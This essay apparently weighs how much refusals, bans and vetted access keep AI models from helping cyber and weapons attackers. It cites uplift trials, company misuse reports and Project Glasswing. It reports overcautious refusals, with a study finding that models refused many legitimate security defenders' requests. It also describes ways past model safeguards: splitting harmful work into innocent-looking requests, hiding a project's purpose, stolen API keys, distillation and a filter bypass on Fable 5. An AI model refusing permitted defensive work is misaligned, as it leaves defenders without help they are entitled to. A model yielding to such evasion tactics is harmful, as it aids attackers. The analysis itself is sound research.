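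Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is a useful check on the perfect scores against a small, well-built office network, because it tested the model on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some of them in widely used products. But it failed to solve most of the medium and hard challenges, and solved none of the hardest ones.

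Irregular was testing GPT-6 Astra in September. If the lag of four to seven months holds, an equally capable open-weight model would appear between January and April 2027, ending defenders' head start. This is only an extrapolation, because AISI has not published a Zero Energy result for any open-weight model.

### Beginners with chatbots and with agents

Uplift is how much a person gains from using a model, so tests of models working alone do not measure it. In 2025, RAND ran a trial in which people attempted capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a practice system to find hidden text. Participants had up to eight hours and the best chatbots available that August. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost no one solved the harder challenges, even among those with some security training.

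Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models carry out tasks on a computer rather than only give advice. Using models from early 2026, Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that required no security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

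The second study had no human participants, so strictly it is not an uplift trial, but it suggests why the first one found so little uplift. The participants in 2025 had to understand the chatbot's advice and carry it out correctly, and an agent removes both steps. A trial that finds no uplift from a chatbot is therefore weak evidence about how much an agent built on a slightly better model would help.

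These results weaken the argument that a model should be withheld because it would help beginners attack simple targets. Opus 4.6 was one of the models that solved RAND's challenges, and GLM-5.2 performs about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks. Beginners can therefore probably already get this help from GLM-5.2, which nobody can withdraw. The case for withholding a model depends on harder attacks, where Kimi K3 still fell well short.

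### Novices in a biology laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. But someone still has to do the laboratory work by hand, and nobody knew whether a beginner could do it successfully with such advice.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest trial of this so far. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five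 tasks that together imitate the skills needed to make a virus. The staff judging the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With numbers this small, the true effect of AI could be anything from cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

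Other measures leaned towards a benefit. The AI group succeeded more often in four of the five tasks. The clearest difference, 68.8% against 55.3%, just missed statistical significance, but the difference in that task was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

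This trial makes it unlikely that those models had a very large effect on those users' success. Experts and professional forecasters had expected such an effect, predicting that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. But the trial does not prove that AI doesn't help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the tasks turned out to be far harder, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

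How well the result applies today depends partly on why the models helped so little. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, and people who used AI more did no better. Both findings fit the common view that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily get from text.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found another reason in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, for which they and a colleague reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The notebooks showed that only 29 people in the AI group had started one task with a plan that could work, not 56 as the original records suggested. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate for the practical part was 41% rather than 21%, and poor manual skill was less of a problem than it had seemed. Many of the people whose plans could not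 work had followed wrong advice from the models, and models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. Nobody can know how many of those people would have failed anyway, but a repeat of the trial with current models could well find more uplift.

Forecasters expected even a large uplift in the laboratory to raise the danger by a smaller factor. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that human-caused outbreaks would become twice as likely if a future repeat of Hong and colleagues' trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. Part of the reason may be that an attacker faces obstacles the trial left out. Participants were given an equipped laboratory and the materials, and they never had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

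### Trials of planning, and one against the next best model

Trials that test only written answers find much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and wrote code. Access to AI raised the share they got right from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a fourfold increase in the odds (the 95% range was 2.6 to 6.9). According to AISI's trends report, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan, compared with people who had only the internet. However, the one part of the novice study that required long written answers about virology showed no benefit.

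The contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that written tests, in which experts judge whether a plan is workable, overstate what a beginner could do in practice, at least with 2025 models.

All of these trials compared AI with no AI. They help to show how much AI adds to the danger, but a company deciding whether to withhold a model needs to know how much more that model offers attackers than the ones they already have. A table of past trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives some indication. In one trial, the uplift ratio was 2.53 for Anthropic's Opus 4 and 1.70 for its weaker Sonnet 4. If both ratios have the same baseline, participants who had to use Sonnet 4 instead of Opus 4 would have performed about a third worse, but still better than with no AI.

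Before releasing its Beam model, the company Reflection tested whether it helped a novice plan work on a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3 did. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes this small trial. Its design is better suited to decisions about release than those of the larger trials, but it was too small for a statistically significant result, covered one virus and involved no laboratory work. Reflection says that laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

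### What refusals cost defenders

Developers usually measure safeguards by how many harmful requests a model refuses. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score. To learn how much safeguards hinder legitimate users, someone also has to count the legitimate requests the model refuses.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend working computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3, an open-weight model.

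Refusals were most common where defenders could least afford them.

| Kind of request | Refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing weaknesses | 22.7% |
| Responding to an intrusion | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. A defender asking about an attack in progress can hardly avoid such words.

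The refusal rate was 21.8% for students who said they were authorised and 11.6% for those who did not mention it. The first group may have been asking about more sensitive things, but that does not fully explain the gap, because the rate fell to 13.7% when the researchers removed only the statement of authorisation from their requests. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models learn to treat such claims as suspicious because attackers often make them. This is reasonable, since a model in a chat cannot check who is typing. But without vetted access, honest defenders have no way to prove that they are authorised.

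These figures probably overstate the problem. They come from a program that searched each answer for typical refusal phrases. In a sample of 200 answers, it counted 50% as refusals, while human judges counted 35%. The program also treated vague or evasive answers as refusals. Some of the requests would worry any developer, such as one from a student who wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application in a network, as training for the team.

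The models are also two years old, and safeguards have changed since then. The study is stronger evidence that developers should measure how often their models refuse defenders than it is of the current refusal rate.

How much a refusal hinders defenders or attackers depends on the next best tool available to them. A student can rephrase the question or try another model. An AI agent that defends a network by itself may be unable to do either, and Campbell and colleagues warn that it could fail without anyone noticing. Many organisations also forbid staff to send confidential data to unapproved services or install their own models. Attackers can pick whichever model refuses least, so the same safeguard can delay a hospital's security team longer than it delays the hospital's attackers.

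### Real choices, active defenders and whole organisations

Participants in these trials had to stick to their assigned task, so the results cannot show whether an attacker who failed would give up, buy a stolen password or attack something easier. Volunteers paid by the hour also have different motives from attackers, who might work on a problem for years if they are determined or stop after an afternoon if they are opportunists. Only records of what attackers have done can show how they respond to failure and how long they persist.

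Tests on undefended networks also don't measure how much a model helps defenders. The same model that speeds up an intruder might help a security team notice the intrusion, and Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests need active defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. Such tests cost much more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. The contests between attacking and defending AI agents in 2025 were an early attempt at this kind of test.

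Defenders' gains are the least studied. None of the trials above randomly assigned security teams to work with or without AI. In one case study, *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI used leading models to search its own cloud systems for unsafe settings. A case study can show that a model finds real problems, but not how many the staff would have found without it.

Trials that randomly assign individuals might still miss most of the benefit to defenders, because a hospital that finds flaws faster is hardly any safer until it also repairs them faster. It might have to let a small team install urgent fixes overnight, test its backups more often and replace machines that nobody can repair. Those changes take months and involve people who never use the model. An attacker working alone can use a new tool the same day, so short trials will tend to capture more of the attacker's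 gain than the defender's.

To measure properly how much a model helps defenders, researchers would have to give it to some hospitals or software projects and not to others, then follow both groups for a year or more. By then the model would be several generations old.

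## What records of AI misuse show about attackers' choice of tools

Researchers chose the tools and tasks in the controlled tests, but real attackers choose their own, and AI companies sometimes detect their activity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them included spies, criminals, propagandists and weapons developers.

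The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, listed here from least to most capable. Fable and the Mythos models are more capable still and have stronger safeguards, and only Fable is open to the general public. Only one case involved Fable or a Mythos model. It was illicit distillation, which means copying a model without permission by training another model on its answers.

This is roughly what we would expect if safeguards push attackers towards weaker tools. But Anthropic picked the cases because they were notable and novel, so they are not a fair sample of all misuse. There are also several other reasons why attackers might not have used the best models.

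### What attackers did with weaker models

Four of the hacking cases give an idea of how much harm was possible without Fable or Mythos.

| Attacker | Reported results |
|---|---|
| A French-speaking political activist | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, including political parties and media outlets |
| Suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Took over a terabyte of data from one technology company and reached an airline's records on tens of millions of passengers |
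| Suspected Russian state spies | Targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe, and stole over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Targeted about 50 organisations and found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month |

The activist, who worked alone, also built a site where anyone could look up a political movement's supporters by name. In one ShinyHunters break-in, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The Russian group had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware and rebuild it if they did.

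Anthropic believes that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people only a year earlier, though nobody watched the same attackers work without AI. It also notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so the harm did not depend only on how much of the work the attackers left to the model.

### Why Fable and Mythos hardly appear

The best evidence that safeguards made a difference comes from Zhipu, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, one of the open-weight models AISI tested. Before releasing its next model, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of leading American models by having them solve practice challenges. It started with Fable but eventually gave up on it because of its safeguards. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

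Few records show a user trying one model, failing, moving to another and giving the reason. However, Zhipu wanted training data, and a company that needs a huge number of good answers is easier to frustrate than a criminal who needs one. Zhipu also used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the other company's model, which may have been about as good at hacking as Fable. Fable's safeguards may therefore have affected which company's model Zhipu copied more than how much Zhipu learned. Anthropic also has an interest in telling this story because it makes Fable's safeguards look good.

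Access restrictions kept another determined attacker from using the model it was after. A Russian-speaking criminal operation that had previously stolen data from hotel booking companies tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. But it stole an AI supplier's API keys, which are passwords that let a program use a model at the owner's expense. It then ran further attacks with the models those keys gave it access to, a near-textbook case of substitution.

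Price is a weaker explanation, at least for the attackers who paid nothing and so had little reason to choose a cheaper model. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys, and ShinyHunters members switched to their victims' keys once they had them.

Price probably mattered more for bulk work that any decent model could do. One Chinese company ran a network of fake dating apps on which Claude wrote about 2.4 million messages to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The company used a smaller model from another developer for simpler jobs, such as suggesting short replies. It seems to have chosen models according to what each job required, and few of its jobs would have needed Fable.

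Attackers also had less time to use Fable, which came out during 2026, while the cases go back to December 2025. If Fable accounted for a tenth of all Claude use over the period, and attackers chose models as other users did, there would still be a 12% chance that none of 20 unrelated cases involved it. If its share was a twentieth, the chance would be 36%. It is hard to say how surprising Fable's near-absence is without knowing its real share.

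Some misuse of Fable may have gone unnoticed. A user can divide a harmful project into small tasks that look innocent, and some services that pass requests to Claude keep no record of them. But Fable's stronger filters should make misuse easier to spot, so a large amount of hidden misuse on Fable alone seems unlikely.

Safeguards and restricted access probably explain part of the pattern. Similarly, in biology, Anthropic's filters limited one researcher to its weakest models. But in the hacking and weapons cases, Anthropic describes only one user, Zhipu, as trying Fable, giving up and going elsewhere.

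### Weapons developers with tools of their own

Anthropic also describes six cases of work on conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In the four that involved designing weapons or their software, the users already had the expertise and hardware and wanted help with programming and documents.

The group in Yemen was developing a guided rocket and two kinds of longer-range missile. Claude refused many of its requests but answered others, because the group hid what the software was for and spread the work over many conversations. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic then banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that worked offline.

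The group therefore had a partial substitute before it lost Claude. It may have expected a ban, grown tired of refusals or wanted something that worked without an internet connection. The tools presumably let it keep testing designs, though a simulator is a poor replacement for a programmer who can explain why a rocket failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

In one of the Chinese cases, a military researcher used Claude to build software for jamming radars and suppressing air defences. Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The software was also connected to an AI model that ran on the researcher's own network. The researcher seems to have used the two models together rather than switching from one to the other, so Enders and Sandler would call them complements. Losing Claude would have slowed the development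 of new versions, but the researcher could have kept using the old ones with the other model.

A surveillance case in Mali shows the same limit more clearly. A consultant who probably worked for the country's intelligence service used Claude to build a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local AI models, and Anthropic acknowledges that banning the consultant stopped the design work but not the surveillance. Unlike SpaceX with its Starlink terminals, an AI company can't switch off software its model helped write.

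### Users who mix or change models

An attacker who loses one company's model can try another's. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reported that more of the groups OpenAI banned seemed to be using several models. A Russian propaganda operation used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators. A Chinese-speaking group that used ChatGPT to write deceptive emails also asked it how DeepSeek could help automate the work, though OpenAI could not tell whether the group went ahead.

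OpenAI also linked an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed in 2025 to people whose accounts OpenAI had banned in 2024. They may have moved to Claude because of the ban, or they may already have been using both companies' models. Neither company could have made the connection from its own records alone.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The reports described a much larger effort against the Chinese government's critics, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and mostly Chinese AI models running on the organisation's own computers. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement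 tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) adds that the reports mentioned plans for a large influence operation partly using Chinese open-weight models.

The refusal probably hindered this user little, because an organisation with hundreds of staff can write its own plan, and this one already had models that no American company could switch off. An individual without such staff or models might have given up.

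Contrary to what this case would suggest, other Chinese groups used ChatGPT even though they could have downloaded a capable Chinese model for free. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two sets of users who wrote posts attacking American data centres and tariffs. They disguised their location because OpenAI blocks access from China. OpenAI could not determine why they chose ChatGPT.

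The attackers may have found that ChatGPT wrote more natural English or made better pictures, or they may just have been used to it. People who go to this trouble must think they are gaining some advantage, so losing access would probably have hurt their work. Losing access might not have made the public much safer, though, because hardly anyone engaged with the posts. OpenAI's February report found that posts written in the same batch could get tens of thousands of views or almost none, and that the popularity of the account mattered more than who or what had written them.

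Records of which model someone used don't always show which one they chose. Anthropic found that the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek had been secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and collecting the answers for training. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, thought Moonshot's Kimi was analysing surveillance footage of a person the customer was tracking, when Claude was actually doing it. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group also sold cheap access to a different model under the name Claude.

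Copying on this scale may also improve the substitutes. Anthropic's experiments suggest that a model trained on a leading model's answers can gain dangerous skills even if few of those answers concern dangerous subjects. The leading model's safeguards do not carry over. If Claude refuses an attacker this year, the attacker might therefore get some of the help it refused next year from an open-weight model trained on Claude's answers.

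### The rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026

In late September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Then, on 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, explains how organisations can defend themselves.

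The attackers were using programs that guide an AI model through an attack from start to finish. Developers had made these programs for red teams, security specialists who attack an organisation with its permission to find its weak points. Criminals had adopted them, as they did Cobalt Strike. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found the programs worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, learned from failure immediately and cost little to run. Attackers had reportedly used Artex, the best known of these programs, against the European Commission in October.

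Attackers powered these programs with either cheap open-weight models or closed models bought from illegal resellers. In terms of the theory, these are different responses to denial. An attacker who switches to an open-weight model accepts a substitute, which limits what they can do, at least for some months. Buying from a reseller gets them the restricted tool itself, so denial may hardly limit them, although they still face the model's refusals and could lose access at any time.

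CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) quotes Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, which is tracking dozens of groups that leave more and more decisions to AI agents. Loui said even older open models such as DeepSeek's could be powerful with good software around them, and their safeguards were easy to overcome. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker did little more than name the target and ask for a way in. The agent found one and used it within 90 minutes.

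"Marked rise" is imprecise, and part of the rise may come from better reporting. These attacks leave many traces, so victims are likely to notice them and recognise that AI was used. But the NCSC sees incidents from many sectors and had no obvious reason to change its methods between September and November, so at least some of the increase is probably real.

The timing fits the theory that better open-weight models caused the rise, since AISI had tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. It fits the spread of the attack programs equally well, and the models and programs work together. The rise also does not show that safeguards had driven attackers away from closed models. Many of the attackers may be newcomers who would never have paid for a closed model, or experienced criminals who added AI to what they already did.

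### Whether these tools are still cruder

An open-weight model running a public attack program is still cruder than the best closed models, which were four to seven months ahead in AISI's tests. It is also noisy, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to stay hidden.

Even without access to the best model, an attacker can be much better equipped than a year earlier, and that is the comparison that matters to a victim. Chatbots gave beginners no measurable help in RAND's 2025 trial, but a year later an agent built on an open-weight model could probably have solved the same challenges for them.

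Cruder tools are also good enough for most targets. The NCSC said that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen. An attacker does not need a model that can break into a modern browser to get into a company that has not installed last year's updates, so Fable would add little against such a target.

Some attackers also went beyond familiar weaknesses. Although Anthropic likewise stresses that the attacks it saw were of familiar kinds, the French-speaking activist broke into at least four websites through an undocumented flaw, and the Chinese-speaking group developed working attacks on several families of security equipment. Both used models below Fable.

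Low cost partly makes up for the attacks' crudeness. The attack programs can run without rest, so a method that usually fails can still succeed if the attacker tries it on enough organisations. Anthropic expects cheaper attacks to make it worthwhile to target victims who used to be too small. Withholding the best models may therefore protect banks and browser makers but do little for a small clinic, where an attacker is more likely to use a cheap model to exploit an old flaw.

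Noisy attacks are easier to catch only if someone is monitoring for them. A bank with its own security team might notice thousands of odd requests and block them, while a small clinic might not notice until it receives a ransom demand. The NCSC also warned that later attack programs might be quieter. Its technology chief for architecture, David Chismon, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defences are not yet dependable enough.

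NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but very likely to make them faster and more efficient. If their aims are fixed, groups denied one tool will usually look for another. How much harm denying the tool prevents depends on whether their aims require the better tool, and much cybercrime apparently does not require it.

### What bans and refusals leave unknown

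When Anthropic says it disrupted a weapons operation, it means it banned every account it could link to the group. Some banned users return right away on other accounts. Alibaba ran the largest copying campaign Anthropic has measured, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Few attackers have that many accounts, but criminals who buy access from a reseller can use the reseller's supply.

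The number of refusals does not show how much harm they prevented. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was developing spyware. The user then split the work into small, harmless-looking requests, got more of them past the safeguards and ended up with working spyware components. The refusals may have delayed the project, but they clearly did not stop nine-tenths of it.

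Refusals sometimes change what happens. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist used stories from anonymous sources instead. If those stories left out the names, the refusal may have protected someone, even though the propaganda continued.

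When an AI company refuses a would-be attacker, it usually sees only that the user has stopped asking. Suppose it refuses 100 would-be attackers and none of them returns. Its records would look the same whether 90 of them gave up or 90 downloaded an open-weight model and carried on, even though the safeguards would have done a great deal of good in the first case and much less in the second. People whom the safeguards deterred from opening an account leave no record.

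Finding out what would have happened without the safeguards would require comparing similar attackers who faced different safeguards. No company could do this as a randomized experiment, because it would have to give some criminals an unguarded model. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given hackers abilities they could not have got elsewhere. That might mean the safeguards worked, that the models of the time had little to offer, or that OpenAI could not see what the hackers did with the results, since it says it cannot verify what happens outside its own service.

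Any such comparison would also have to include how much safeguards hinder legitimate users. OpenAI estimated in the same report that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. Banning a scammer's account doesn't affect the people checking for scams, but a filter that blocked every message resembling a scam would also block their questions.

Investigators who start from the victims' side can still track attackers who switch to open-weight models, which AI companies cannot do. But analysts told CyberScoop that attackers increasingly write new software for each attack. That makes it harder to link two attacks to the same group, and so to notice when a group has changed its tools.

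The companies could learn more by combining their records. When one of them tightens its safeguards, the others could check whether the same people or the same kinds of request turn up on their services over the next few weeks. Security companies could look for a matching rise in attacks that use open-weight models. This would miss anyone who gave up or worked entirely offline, but it would give a rough lower limit on how many attackers switch.

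## Early access for cyber defenders and the withdrawal of June 2026

The attackers the NCSC described exploited known weaknesses, and defenders can stop most such attacks by installing updates. But no update exists for a flaw that nobody has reported. During 2026, AI developers gave selected defenders early access to their strongest models, hoping the defenders would find and repair such flaws before attackers had equally capable models.

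### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in early April with about 50 partners. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. These organisations make or run software that much of the world depends on, so one repair in their code can protect millions of people.

Anthropic and its partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May, according to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. The model also helped staff at one bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

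On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200. Many of the new members supply power, water, health care or communications. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced tools. By that estimate, the expanded programme reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

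Public disclosures of serious software flaws surged in the same period. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counted about 1,500 high- or critical-severity flaws that notable organisations published in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Companies usually announce a flaw in their own software when they release the fix, so much of the surge probably consists of flaws that had been fixed. Glasswing may not account for all of it, because OpenAI had started a similar effort.

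### How many flaws anyone repaired

Anthropic has withheld most details of the flaws in its partners' software to protect their customers. Apart from a few cases such as Mozilla's 271 fixes, the share of flaws fixed is public only for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. It ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects and in May published the results for serious flaws.

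| Serious flaws in open-source software, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by a person | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Known to be repaired | 75 |

The reported flaws include some that maintainers had asked to receive without a human check first. Only 14% of the reported flaws had a known repair. Anthropic gave three explanations: many reports were only weeks old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who repair flaws already had too much work. Some maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

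Anthropic also stated that a serious flaw takes two weeks to repair on average. Because the programme was less than seven weeks old, that average probably covers only the flaws already repaired, which would tend to be the easy ones.

Later figures cover flaws of every severity. According to a post on Openwall (2026), a site where open-source developers discuss security, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May and knew of 97 repairs, or 6%. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 repairs, or 12%. Between those dates, it reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three repairs a day. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to work through the existing reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. The actual backlog is somewhat smaller, because some repairs go uncounted and some reports need no repair.

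Outsiders have questioned the figures. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier (2026) found something "fishy" in so many flaws being found and so few repaired, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic has since filled in a public ledger of individual flaws. About five months after the launch, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared this ledger with Anthropic's summary page, which counted 421 repaired flaws while the ledger listed 202.

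Garrity also found that Anthropic had withdrawn 245 reports, more than the ledger listed as repaired, and doubted Anthropic's claim that over 90% of the findings were real. The comparison is a little unfair because withdrawals will accumulate before repairs do: a maintainer can reject a bad report in an afternoon but may need months to repair a real flaw. The difference in severity ratings is harder to dismiss. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. If an overworked volunteer receives ten reports marked urgent and five are not, checking those five takes time that could have gone into repairs.

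Eighteen of the flaws in the ledger already had a fix when Anthropic reported them. Garrity, whose company VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, treats this as a downside of slow reporting. It is also mild evidence against Rescorla's view that different people rarely find the same flaws.

### Who has the capacity to repair

Companies repair their own code much faster than open-source projects do. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its scanning product Claude Security, business customers used it to repair more than 2,100 flaws. They used Opus 4.7, which was available to any customer and weaker than Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed the difference in speed mostly to who was doing the work. A company can assign its own staff to its own software, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and on careful reporting between strangers.

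Cost also limits which defenders can use Mythos. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, the security specialist Alex Stamos said that the security company Palo Alto Networks had spent about $1 million running Mythos on its code. No volunteer project could pay that. In August, Anthropic promised $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software, on top of $4 million in earlier donations. But credits pay for the use of a model, and maintainers lack people's time. The credits will therefore help only as far as the model can take over checking and repair, which some of the grants are meant to test.

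There is less evidence about public bodies. The nine British government organisations that scanned their own code fixed every critical weakness they found, but they had a month set aside and staff to do it. A small council or public hospital often runs software it did not write and cannot repair, so it has to wait for the supplier's update and then find someone to install it. In July, the White House launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which Moussouris describes as an attempt to coordinate scanning, confirm findings and decide which repairs to make first.

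### Vetted access in three tiers

Defenders join Glasswing by invitation. Others can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which loosens model safeguards for people whose identity and work Anthropic has checked. Since October 2026 the programme has had three tiers, all of which cover recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

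| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals, including open-source maintainers | Organisations that test security by attacking with permission | Organisations that test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers |
| What it unlocks | Responding to intrusions, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Authorised high-risk tests of critical systems |
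| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None, because the US government takes part |

Some uses remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion, election interference, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. Approved users may still have requests refused, and Anthropic keeps records of most of their activity to detect misuse.

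An individual applicant needs official photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation needs a registration number and must confirm that its logins require more than a password and that it replaces its API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December the lowest tier will no longer allow long-lived keys. These rules on keys address a weakness, since criminals who used Claude in 2026 often did so with keys stolen from paying customers.

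Red-team applicants must meet stricter requirements, such as background checks on staff and proof of professional certification or earlier work. A new testing firm would struggle to qualify, because a small firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year. Independent researchers cannot apply for the upper tiers. The requirements for ordinary defenders are light, but the programme is open only to paying customers.

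Anthropic has also tried to give defenders results without giving them the model. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs. They cannot ask it to write an exploit. Partner companies can build similar products that return only a patch or an alert. This puts separability into practice, and it could reach a hospital that would never qualify for direct access. The separation is incomplete, because a list of flaws in one organisation's code can reveal weaknesses in others that run some of the same open-source code, as most do. But a reader would still have to turn a flaw into a working attack, which is the step where Mythos models are furthest ahead.

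OpenAI has its own vetting programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and a product called Daybreak. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* describes Daybreak as similar to Anthropic's models in its ability to find and repair flaws. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in June, the first customers needed US government approval, so for a time the government rather than OpenAI decided which defenders got access.

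### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with filters that send requests about hacking or biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Within days, the government learned that researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and hosts its models, had found a way around Fable 5's filters.

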